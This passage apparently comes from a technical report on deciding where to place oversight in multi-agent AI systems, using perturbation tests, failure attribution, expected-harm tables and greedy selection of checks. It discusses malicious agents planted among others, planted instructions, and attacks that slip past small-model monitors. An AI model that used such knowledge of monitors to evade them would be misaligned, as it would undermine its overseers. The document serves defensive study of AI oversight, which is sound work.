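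Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other datasets the correlation was 0.35 and 0.33, which makes the 0.3 in the fleet calculation plausible.

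Forecasting errors were even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

All four studies gave every model the same questions. Agents in a deployment usually do different jobs, so their mistakes probably coincide less often than the models' did. The figures apply most directly where agents repeat or check one another's work, which is also where a team relies on their mistakes being independent.

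*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using two different models made their failures less correlated, but choosing models from different companies didn't reduce the correlation further. With models from two companies, both agents failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one did, compared with the roughly 23% that would be expected if their failures were independent.

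Much of that 79% may reflect the handoff, because the second agent works from the first one's output. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of common exposure with that of errors passed from one agent to the next. Comparing runs in which both agents used the same model with runs in which they used different models gives better evidence of common exposure, although the replacement models also differed in ability. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one alternative model from the same company and one from another, which is too few to support a general rule about suppliers.

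*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also recommends comparing how models behave instead of counting providers, which can overstate diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. It also cites one in which a majority vote over three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Diversity can therefore be worth paying for, provided the team measures the benefit on its own tasks.

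A team can estimate correlations from its logs by comparing how often two agents fail on the same task with how often they would fail together if their failures were independent. Pairs that share a model but exchange no messages are the most informative. Like incident scores, though, these correlations don't distinguish a common cause from contagion. To tell them apart, Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately changing something, such as which agents can communicate.

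Common exposure can also cause reviewers to miss the same flaws. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied AI agents that wrote code and AI panels that reviewed it. Working in groups reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common over successive rounds in code the reviewers had rated fit to use. Many of these blind spots appeared across different models. A team that tests AI reviewers with planted errors should therefore count the misses for each kind of flaw, because the overall detection rate can be good even when every reviewer misses one kind.

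Agents on the same model can also cause trouble by making the same reasonable choice at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they have different histories and run on different models.

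Adding the job system to the map would show where the overload was, but the overload happened because every agent had chosen the same tactic. Limiting how often each agent can submit a request, or making agents wait different lengths of time before retrying, would reduce the damage without changing the model.

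## Testing a ranking by changing one component at a time

A perturbation test measures the damage that centralities and contagion models predict from a map and some assumed probabilities. The team changes one component's output in a test copy of the system and records what changes downstream.

For the claims example, the insurer could test 40 past claims as follows:

1. Choose claims that cover everything the system does, such as a burst pipe, a stolen bicycle and a loss that the policy excludes.
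2. Run each claim several times without changing anything, and save every component's output and the order in which the components ran.
3. Replace one component's output with a different but plausible one. The document store (D) might return an exclusion that isn't in the policy.
4. Rerun everything that comes after that point.
5. Measure how much the payment and the letter changed, and whether the agents did the work in a different order.
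6. Reset the test copy and repeat with the next component.

The unaltered runs matter because language models don't give the same answer every time. If the payment varies in two of ten unaltered runs, then seeing it change in three of ten runs with a component altered is almost no evidence that the component affects it. The test copy also needs stand-ins for tools with lasting effects, so that the payment agent (P) doesn't pay anyone. Unless the team clears shared stores between runs, a false exclusion from one test can affect the next.

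The change to a component's output should match the type of failure the ranking is meant to address. Replacing the output with a plausible lie tests a ranking for false claims, and deleting it tests a ranking for outages.

### How CAIR scores an agent

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, developed a detailed version of this test for AI agents. The name stands for Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker. A language model rewrites one agent's output so that it differs as much as possible from the original but is still a valid response to the same input. Another model converts texts into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings, so that CAIR can calculate a distance between any two texts. An agent's score is:

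score = α × [F − (k/J) × A] + β × W

F is the distance between the original final output and the new one, and A is the distance between the agent's original output and the rewritten one. J is the total number of agent runs in the original task, and k is how many of those runs were left, including the altered one. W counts the changes to which agents ran and in what order. Giloni and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.4, and suggest a higher β when agents are freer to choose which agent acts next. If an agent runs several times, CAIR keeps that agent's highest score.

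Subtracting A stops an agent from scoring highly just because its rewrite was drastic. But it also penalises agents that act early, because k/J is largest at the start of a task. Suppose a planner, a drafter and a reviser work in sequence, and changing either the planner's or the reviser's output by 0.5 changes the final text by 0.5. The planner's bracket is 0.5 − (3/3 × 0.5) = 0, while the reviser's is 0.5 − (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.33. The planner scores zero even though a fault in its output changes the final text as much as a fault in the reviser's. A team that wants to measure damage should therefore use F alone and keep its rewrites about equally drastic.

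Distance in meaning is also a poor measure of harm. "Pay $500" and "Pay $5,000" are close in meaning, so the insurer would do better to record the overpayment. CAIR alters only agents, so it would not test D, but the same steps work for a tool or a data source.

### How CAIR compared with centrality

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 workflows that a chain of language models generated from short descriptions of tasks, such as suggesting gifts or planning a trip. The workflows had 230 functions in total, each a different kind of request. Ten workflows were fixed chains of agents. In another ten, an orchestrator chose which agent acted next. In the last ten, a router sent each request down one of three branches.

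Nobody knew the true ranking of the agents, so the researchers built a reference ranking. For each function, they ran 150 requests and fitted a statistical model that predicted the final output from the difference between each agent's input and output. They scored the agents using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The table shows how often each method's top agent matched the reference's.

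| Method | Fixed chains | Orchestrator | Router | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIR | 35% | 100% | 93% | 76% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 48% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Betweenness | 29% | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| Random choice | 19% | 17% | 12% | 16% |

The orchestrator column is weak evidence, because the rule of watching the coordinator would also have scored 100%. Without the orchestrator workflows, CAIR averages 64%, eigenvector centrality 24% and betweenness 15%. In the routed workflows, both centrality measures used a map of all three branches, although each request went down only one. Recalculating them on the branch that ran might have improved their results.

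Eigenvector centrality was more accurate than CAIR at identifying the top agent in fixed chains, but a team with room for several agents on its watch list would care more about the top group. In chains, CAIR's top two agents were the same pair as the reference's 84% of the time, compared with 57% for eigenvector centrality. Giloni and colleagues note that agents late in a chain had more influence according to every method, including the reference. They didn't compare CAIR with the simple rule of picking the last agent.

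The reference is the weakest part of the comparison. It comes from ordinary runs in which nobody altered an agent, so it gives higher scores to agents whose work varies with the final text. An agent that does the same essential job every time could score low. If two agents' outputs always vary together, the fitted model can't separate their effects. The percentages therefore measure CAIR's agreement with another estimate, not its accuracy.

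Two researchers from the team judged which ranking was better in the 70% of cases where the two full rankings differed. They preferred CAIR's ranking 58% of the time overall, but only 48% for routed workflows.

Giloni and colleagues also tried a more realistic workflow, in which a top-level supervisor directs a research team and a writing team. CAIR ranked the research team's supervisor second when the task was only to search the web, and the writing team's supervisor second when it was only to write. Betweenness gave the same ranking for every task. An oversight team should probably keep a separate ranking for each kind of task, as CAIR does. When a new request arrives, CAIR finds the most similar request it has already tested and uses that request's ranking.

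### What the test costs and what the ranking is good for

If a task involves J activations, each being one run of one agent, CAIR needs about J(J+1)/2 activations to test all the agents. Altering the first agent means rerunning all the others, altering the second means rerunning one fewer, and so on. The formula also counts one model call to write each alteration, but not the original run.

The longest analysis in the study had 13 activations and took 24 minutes. From this, Giloni and colleagues estimate that analyzing 15 tasks with 70 activations each, about the length of the chain at DBS, would take roughly a week. The reruns would involve about 37,000 activations in total. They don't depend on one another, so a team could run them in parallel to finish sooner, but it would still pay for every activation. Repeating each test ten times to average out random variation would cost ten times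 as much.

Testing a small system takes a modest number of activations. The claims example has five agents, so if each runs once, testing a claim once takes 15 activations. Testing 40 claims ten times each would take 6,000.

To show a use for the rankings, the researchers checked for toxic content in nine workflows. Checking only the top-ranked half of the agents, rather than all of them, cut running time by 28% and reduced the rate of non-toxic outputs by an average of 5%. In workflows with an orchestrator, the rate of non-toxic outputs fell by 13%.

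When the researchers used the reference ranking to choose the agents, running time fell by 26% but the rate of non-toxic outputs fell by 11%. So CAIR did better than its reference at a practical task, which is another reason not to treat the reference as the truth. The researchers didn't test a random half of the agents or a half chosen by centrality, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the ranking.

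### Whether a formula could replace the test

A team would not need a perturbation test if it could use a formula to calculate the result from the map and a few facts about each agent. Liu and colleagues compared such a formula with measured results in their study of how slanted opinions spread through networks of agents.

The researchers first tested individual agents. Each agent read answers from five others, and the researchers had slanted some of those answers for or against one of 56 values, such as equality or wealth. The agent then answered ten yes-or-no questions about that value, and an AI judge scored its answers from 0 to 10. The researchers used these scores to measure susceptibility, which is how closely an agent's answers followed what it read. Averaged over all 56 values, susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, and GPT-4o scored 0.41.

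For their tests on whole networks, they compared the measured change in the final outputs with this prediction:

predicted shift = susceptibility × share of final outputs the agent can reach / (1 + number of inputs)

In the claims example, the final outputs are the payment and the letter. With a susceptibility of 0.5, the formula gives 0.25 for the coordinator (C), 0.17 for the research agent (R) and 0.08 for the assessor (A). R scores lower than C because it has two inputs and C has one.

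Across 144 combinations of value, layout and position, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.34, so the formula left about 88% of the variance unexplained. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that interactions between agents have effects that simple statistics don't capture. But the formula also doesn't account for how far a slant has to travel, and the correlation combines results from networks of different sizes, which they say are not directly comparable.

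The formula's predictions sometimes matched the measured shifts much better within a single layout. The correlation was 0.67 in mesh networks and 0.52 in chains, but −0.23 in star-shaped networks, where higher predictions tended to go with smaller measured shifts. Many deployments are stars with a coordinator at the centre, and the formula cannot replace testing in them.

Averaging over several outputs can also hide damage. In a further 60 cases, Liu and colleagues recorded both the average movement across outputs and the largest. The average was 10% of the intended slant, and the largest was 20%. In 15 cases, one output moved by more than 30%. Some of the difference may be chance, because each case had only three runs and the largest of several noisy figures tends to be too high. Still, the insurer should record payments and letters separately, because a harmless letter could otherwise hide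 a badly wrong payment.

Liu and colleagues ran a control in which agents received messages that were confident but contained nothing about the value in question. For the ten values they tested, these messages moved answers by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 for slanted messages. Nearly a third of the effect may therefore have come from confident wording. Other teams can check for this by adding a control that rewords an output but keeps its meaning.

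### Backups, pairs and Shapley values

Changing one component at a time can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose the insurer adds a second web search tool as a backup. Breaking either tool alone does no damage because the research agent switches to the other, so both score zero. But if both fail, every claim that needs a repair price stops.

Checks can hide a component's importance in the same way. Suppose the assessor refuses to approve a claim when R's summary contradicts the policy wording in D. The assessor then catches a false exclusion that appears in only one of them, but makes a wrong decision when the same false exclusion appears in both.

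Testing pairs would reveal these cases, but a system with 80 components has 3,160 pairs. Most of the tests would probably find nothing. In the simulated Polish power grid, fewer than one pair in a thousand caused a further outage.

Shapley values offer a more systematic remedy. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members, and they can divide damage among components in the same way. Imagine breaking all n components one after another, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average extra damage at the moment it breaks:

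Shapley(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [damage(B and i) − damage(B)]

B is the set of components that broke before i, and the sum covers all n! orders. Suppose that losing both search tools stops 60 of every 100 claims, losing either one alone stops none, and losing a photo reader with no backup stops the other 40. The photo reader always adds 40. Each search tool adds 60 if it breaks after the other, which happens in half the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 30. Testing each component alone would have scored the photo reader 40 and each search tool 0.

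Calculating exact values requires testing every combination of components, which isn't feasible with 80. A team can estimate the values by sampling random orders, breaking the components one by one in each order, and averaging the extra damage each component causes. With 200 orders, this takes 16,000 runs per task, compared with 80 for changing one component at a time. If a component's extra damage has a standard deviation of 30 claims across orders, the standard error of its estimated value is about 2 claims.

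CAIR calculated the Shapley values for its reference on the fitted model instead of the real workflow. This takes less computation, but the fitted model's errors carry over into the values.

Shapley values can also overstate the risk from components with backups, because they give as much weight to many components failing at once as to one failing alone. If the search tools each fail independently on one day in 100, both will be down on about one day in 10,000. In that case, the photo reader's value of 40, compared with 30 for each search tool, greatly understates how much riskier it is. But if the two tools share a host, they may often fail together.

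Testing only the pairs of components that could plausibly fail together or compensate for each other's failures takes less work than testing every pair. These include a tool and its backup, an agent and its reviewer, and components that depend on the same supplier.

### Tracing real incidents back to a component

A perturbation test covers only the faults the team thought to introduce, so real incidents provide a second check. If a ranking is meant to find where failures start, a large share of real failures should start in the components near the top.

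An incident has to be traced to the right component before it can count for or against a ranking. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard definition of the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. This is a perturbation test in reverse, because it repairs one step of a failed run instead of damaging one step of a successful run.

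In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A dependency map would show the path from the program to the answer, but not whether the program or the agent made the mistake. When Guo, Long and Zhang told an AI judge which steps depended on which, its accuracy improved only some of the time. Adding an assessment of how each agent had used its input raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

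AI judges have become better at finding the decisive step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 found it in about 30% of failures in the automatically generated part of Who&When, a collection of failed runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports 52% on the same part with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of the improvement came from the newer model, which scored 40% when it read the whole record. The rest came from a method that starts at the final result, works back through handoffs and repeated details, and shows the model mainly the steps it finds.

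Long records are still difficult. The table gives CoLFA's results for all of Who&When and for LongRCA, a collection of much longer runs.

| Collection | Failures | Average steps | Judge | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 22% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 24% |

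The judges had the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA, and Luo and colleagues didn't test Claude on LongRCA. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of length with these differences.

To rank components, a team needs to identify the right agent but not the exact step, so the higher column is the one that matters. Whether 70% is good enough depends on which agents the judge wrongly blames. Suppose R causes 60 of 100 failures and A causes 40, and the judge attributes 70% of each correctly. If it attributes all the rest to P, perhaps because the errors become visible there, the count is 42 for R, 30 for P and 28 for A. P would then rank above A even though it caused none of the failures. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other agents, R would still rank above A, and P would stay well below both.

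Some published accuracy figures are much higher, but they come from tests on planted errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the faulty step from the words in each record. It was right 91% of the time on Who&When Pro, where researchers had planted the errors, and 27% on a collection of natural failures.

Who&When Pro has reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. But the inserted errors are easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the two agent systems in the collection that record the agents' reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs.

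In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

On a third collection, which mixed planted and natural errors, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time were both 50% accurate overall. But the classifier found 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A team choosing an attribution tool should therefore look at its accuracy on natural errors.

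The same caution applies to tools that trace attacks while a system is running. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the agent where a planted attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the system and the type of test. They also tried to identify the agent that amplified the attack most and the one that relayed it to the others, but they got all three right in only 33% to 51% of cases. Relays were the hardest to identify because they look like ordinary hubs, which also receive and send a lot of text.

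Rerunning a failed task with one suspected cause changed can confirm or rule out that cause. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that tests a theory about a failure by changing the suspected step and running the task again. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, reruns failures where possible, varying the model, its instructions and the tools separately. If the cause is still unclear, it records several causes or labels the cause unknown. A team could have an AI judge suggest two or three possible causes per incident, rerun the task with each one corrected, and count only the incidents where a correction fixed the outcome.

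Xu and Gao's findings also matter for perturbation tests, because an AI-written alteration is a planted error. If downstream agents can recognize it by its wording, they may reject it more often than they would a natural mistake, and the test will understate the damage. Errors from confirmed incidents are better test material. When the insurer finds that R once misread an exclusion, it can save R's exact words and insert them into the test copy for similar claims.

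## Turning scores into an oversight plan

A perturbation test measures the damage a component does when it goes wrong, but an oversight plan also has to account for how often that happens. Expected harm combines damage and frequency. A document store that could spoil every claim but rarely fails may need less attention than a search tool that does moderate damage several times a year.

### Expected harm on the claims map

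expected harm(v) = q(v) × Σ r(v, w) × d(w)

Here q(v) is the chance that a fault starts at component v in a given month, r(v, w) is the chance that the fault reaches component w, and d(w) is the damage it does there. The sum includes v itself, with r(v, v) = 1. A team can calculate r from a contagion model, or replace the whole sum with the damage it measured in a perturbation test.

Suppose that in the claims example a wrong payment does 100 units of damage, a fault in any other component does 1, and every arrow has an adoption probability of 0.5. Assume also that the search tool (S) returns something false and harmful in 10% of months, because anyone can publish a web page. The monthly chance is 1% for the document store (D), which only staff can edit, and 0.5% for each other component.

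A fault in S does 1 unit of damage at S itself. On average it does another 0.5 at the research agent (R), 0.25 at the coordinator (C), 0.125 each at the assessor (A) and the letter writer (L), and 6.25 at the payment agent (P). The total is 8.25, and 10% of that is 0.825 a month.

| Component | Monthly chance of a fault | Average damage per fault | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, web search | 10% | 8.25 | 0.825 |
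| P, payment agent | 0.5% | 100 | 0.500 |
| D, document store | 1% | 31 | 0.310 |
| A, assessor | 0.5% | 51 | 0.255 |
| C, coordinator | 0.5% | 27 | 0.135 |
| R, research agent | 0.5% | 14.5 | 0.073 |
| L, letter writer | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |

The search tool comes first, although its faults do the second-least damage, after the letter writer's. P scored zero on expected spread but comes second here because the sum now includes the damage where the fault starts. The coordinator, which came first by betweenness, is fifth, and it stays fifth if a wrong payment does 10 or 1,000 units of damage instead of 100. The search tool's lead is less secure, because P would overtake it if the search tool's monthly chance of a fault were below about 6%.

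The fault chances are the hardest input to estimate. A chance of 0.5% a month means one fault about every 17 years on average, so no team will learn it by watching a single agent. A year without a fault is weak evidence that the chance is low, because a component with a 22% chance each month has about a 5% chance of getting through a year without one. Teams can get a better estimate by pooling similar components. For example, two faults among 40 similar agents in a year suggest a monthly chance of about 0.4% for each. Where pooling isn't possible, a team should probably sort components into a few broad bands and check whether its plan changes when a component moves up or down a band.

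### Where a check removes the most harm

The component that causes the most harm isn't necessarily the best place for a check. Suppose a check examines everything a component produces and catches 90% of faults, wherever they started, before they do damage at that component or spread to others. The table shows how much expected harm a check at each component would remove, both on its own and when payments already have one.

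| Component checked | Harm removed by the only check | Harm removed after a payment check |
|---|---|---|
| P, payment agent | 1.659 | – |
| A, assessor | 1.234 | 0.145 |
| C, coordinator | 0.821 | 0.138 |
| R, research agent | 0.754 | 0.172 |
| S, web search | 0.743 | 0.236 |
| D, document store | 0.279 | 0.051 |
| L, letter writer | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The total expected harm is 2.10 a month. On its own, a check on payments removes 79% of it and a check on search results removes 35%. Together they remove 90%, less than the sum of the two, because most of the harm from bad search results comes from wrong payments, and the payment check already catches most of those. Adding the search check after the payment check therefore removes another 0.236 a month, compared with 0.743 when the search check is used alone.

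The coordinator and the research agent rank higher as places for a check than as places where harm starts, because faults from S and D pass through them. This is another reason to keep separate lists for auditing and for checks.

These figures also depend on the catch rate. If tired reviewers caught fewer than about 67% of wrong payments, a check on the assessor that still caught 90% would remove more harm. A team should measure its reviewers' catch rate at their normal workload before relying on them for the most valuable check.

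### Choosing several checks

A payment check makes every other check except the one on letters less valuable. Mathematicians describe this pattern as diminishing returns, or submodularity. Let H(X) be the harm that a set of checks X removes. H has diminishing returns if, for every check v outside B,

H(A and v) − H(A) ≥ H(B and v) − H(B) whenever B contains all of A

Greedy selection accounts for the overlap between checks because it recalculates the value of the remaining checks after each pick. On the claims map, it picks P and then S, which together remove 90% of the harm. Taking the top two from the first column of the table, P and A, removes 86%.

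Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with fixed rankings for the related task of choosing the best group of spreaders. They used a network of 10,748 physicists, linked if they had written a paper together, and chose up to 30 starting points. In one model of influence, the greedy group reached about 18% more people than the physicists with the most connections, and over 40% more than those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were close together and reached the same people. In another model, where each link had a 10% chance of passing on influence, a single well-chosen physicist reached almost a quarter of the network. Once the group had more than 12 members, random choice worked better than either ranking.

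Their guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result rests on a general theorem. For k checks of equal cost, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let H* be the harm that the best possible set of k checks would remove, and H the harm that the checks chosen so far remove. Adding the whole best set to them would remove at least H* − H more.
2. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from the checks in the best set add up to at least their joint gain. At least one of them must therefore remove (H* − H)/k or more by itself.
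3. The greedy method picks the most valuable check available, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
4. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of H*. That is 25% for two checks and 34% for eight, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%.

The theorem requires that adding a check never increases harm and that returns always diminish. Kempe and colleagues show that the second condition can fail for complex contagion. If each node adopts only after a fixed share of its neighbours have, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best group, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

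Returns can also increase when a fault can reach the same place by two routes. Suppose two agents each summarise the same policy for the assessor, and one false summary is enough to mislead it. Checking only one agent achieves nothing, because the false information still arrives through the other, but checking both works. A greedy method would give each check a value of zero and might choose neither. A team can avoid this by having each check halt the whole claim instead of just removing the bad summary. Checking either agent is then enough, and a second check adds less than the first.

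Contamination sensors in water pipes work like alarms. In a 2006 contest, 13 teams placed sensors in a computer model of a city's water network with 12,527 nodes, and an entry based on greedy selection scored 24% higher than the runner-up. A sensor's value can only fall as others join the plan, so the winning entry's program could skip recalculating any sensor whose old value was already too low for it to be chosen next. This cut the time needed to choose 20 sensors from about 30 hours to one hour.

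The guarantee covers average harm, not the worst case, and the worst case matters more if an attacker can find out where the checks are. The guarantee also assumes that all checks cost the same. If a payment check cost more than about 2.2 times as much as a search check, the search check would remove more harm per dollar. But choosing only by harm removed per dollar can fill a plan with cheap checks and leave no budget for an expensive one that would remove much more harm. A sensible precaution is to build one plan by total harm removed and another by harm removed per dollar, and keep the better one.

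### Scores that add instead of multiply

Some published scores add up a component's features instead of multiplying chance by damage. *MAS-Shield* adds each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness, then audits the 30% of agents with the highest totals. If an audited agent's output passes, the system skips the agents before it; if the output fails, the system traces the error back through them. Skipping is safe only when everything those agents produced passed through the audited one. In the claims example, a correct decision by the assessor doesn't show that the letter writer received the right standard paragraph from D.

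*MAS-Shield*, unlike Giloni and colleagues' guardrail test of CAIR, includes a random baseline. Its researchers put one malicious agent among six and gave the group multiple-choice commonsense questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layout | No defence | Audit random agents | Audit the highest scorers | Audit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
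| Ring | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Everyone connected | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Star | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |

Averaged over the five layouts, the attack lowered performance by 23.5 percentage points. Auditing random agents recovered 20.2 of those points and auditing the highest scorers recovered 22.5, so most of the benefit came from auditing at all rather than from choosing agents by score. The score made the most difference in the star layout, where watching the coordinator would also have meant auditing the hub. The researchers did not compare the score with that rule or with degree alone, or test other weights. The paper's headline figure, a 92.5% recovery from attacks, measures the whole defence rather than the method of choosing agents.

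On the claims map, the top 30% is two components. If closeness ignores the direction of the arrows, these are the coordinator and the research agent. Checks on these two would remove 45% of the expected harm, half as much as checks on payments and search results. The payment agent ranks at the bottom because it has only one connection, zero betweenness and the joint-lowest closeness on the map.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks that accounts for what an agent is allowed to do:

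score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points if it only reads internal data to 5 if it takes irreversible actions. A cap of 20 on the tool total stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. In one example, an agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 out of a possible 38. But 40 read-only tools have the same tool total as four tools that can execute trades.

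A second score adds 15 points for each upstream agent that has failed its tests and 5 for each upstream agent that the system has blocked as a result. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and made the one that directs trades fail. The score of an agent that formats reports rose from 4.8 to 29.8, while the failed agent's score stayed at 35.2. The penalties therefore measure how exposed an agent is to failures upstream. They could help a team decide which agents to re-examine after an incident, but they don't help it find the agent whose failure would do the most harm.

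The system also blocks every agent downstream of a failure. In the simulation it blocked all six downstream agents and no others, but the rule guarantees that result. On the claims map, a failed test at the search tool would stop all five agents, even though a false search result has only a 6% chance of reaching the payment agent. The simulation used no language models, and Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights and penalties themselves. They say anyone deploying the system would need to calibrate the cap on tools against operational data.

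Open-source software has a longer-established additive score. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a criticality score for software projects:

score = Σ α(i) × {log[1 + s(i)] / log[1 + max(s(i), T(i))]} / Σ α(i)

Here s(i) is a signal such as the number of contributors, T(i) is the level that earns full credit, and α(i) is the signal's weight. In the original version, the number of contributors and the estimated number of dependent projects each have a weight of 2, and no other signal has a weight above 1. The logarithms compress large differences, so a project with 500 dependents gets 47% of full credit for that signal, even though full credit requires 500,000.

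A project with one contributor gets only 8% of the credit for contributors. The thanklessly maintained project in Nebraska would therefore score higher if thousands of people worked on it, even though it would then be less likely to collapse. The score is better at finding large, active projects than fragile ones. Its weights, like those of the Basel score, are based on judgement rather than a record of past failures.

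Expected harm also depends on guesses, but a team can check each one. Incident logs provide evidence of how likely a fault is, perturbation tests measure how far it spreads, and financial records show what a wrong payment costs. No comparable measurement could show that betweenness deserves the same weight as degree. A team that prefers an additive score for its simplicity should at least vary the weights and see which components stay on its watch list.

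### Matching the oversight to the component

A high score shows that a component needs attention, but the right kind depends on what the component does. Sources such as S and D need screening. Search results arrive constantly, so an automated filter has to examine them. Staff change the policy wording in D much less often than agents read it, so the insurer can have a second person approve each edit, which takes far less time than checking every claim that uses the wording.

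For agents that carry information, such as R and C, the aim is to limit what they can pass on. Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents fill in named fields instead of writing free text. In their insurance example, one agent gives the next a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount and a list of documents. A program can then reject a form with a missing policy number or an amount above the policy's limit. The program can't detect a false exclusion that fits the form, so the assessor still needs access to the original wording.

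They also recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another. For example, when the coordinator asks the assessor to value a claim, the request should carry authority for that claim only. This limits the damage from a planted instruction even if nobody detects it.

Irreversible actions need a check immediately before they happen. Reid and colleagues advise confirming authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task, because permissions and circumstances can change during the task. The payment agent should verify that the insurer has approved this amount for this customer, rather than treat the assessor's message as proof. Holding payments for an hour would also give a reviewer time to cancel one. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent or withdraw its access to a tool.

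A two-stage check can reduce reviewers' workload. In *MAS-Shield*, three small models check each selected output, and if any of them flags it, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. The small models alone raised false alarms on 11% to 13% of harmless outputs, and the panel reduced this to between 2% and 3%. At Uber's 60,000 runs a week, with one check per run, that would cut false alarms from about 7,000 to about 1,500. But faults that all three small models miss never reach the panel, and *MAS-Shield* acknowledges that attacks built on several steps of reasoning may get past the small models.

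Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest. These recommendations are reasonable, but their report mostly describes how the controls should work and doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents. A team could test its own controls by putting known faults through the system with each control on and then off.

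### Suppliers that everyone depends on

The expected-harm table leaves out M, the language model that all five agents share. At an adoption probability of 0.5, a fault in M does about 70 units of damage on average. If M has the same 0.5% monthly chance of a fault as the agents, its expected harm is 0.349, which puts it third, ahead of the document store. A payment check would reduce this to 0.050, as long as the check doesn't also run on M.

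The insurer can't inspect its supplier's model as closely as its own agents. Financial regulators have the same difficulty with technology companies that many banks rely on, and some now designate the most important ones for direct oversight. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets four main criteria:

- how far a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it
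- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how much they rely on the supplier for critical functions
- how hard the supplier would be to replace

These criteria resemble reach, weighted damage and substitutability. Like the Basel score, they leave out the chance of failure, so designating a supplier does not mean regulators judge it unsafe. Regulators have better data than a public map would give them, because the law requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts.

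In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with data providers such as Bloomberg, but no company that specialises in developing AI models. Regulators can inspect designated suppliers, issue recommendations, and fine a supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection. The fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

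The UK gave its Treasury a similar power in 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It considers how important the supplier's services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. Rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any. A parliamentary committee urged it to act by the end of 2026.

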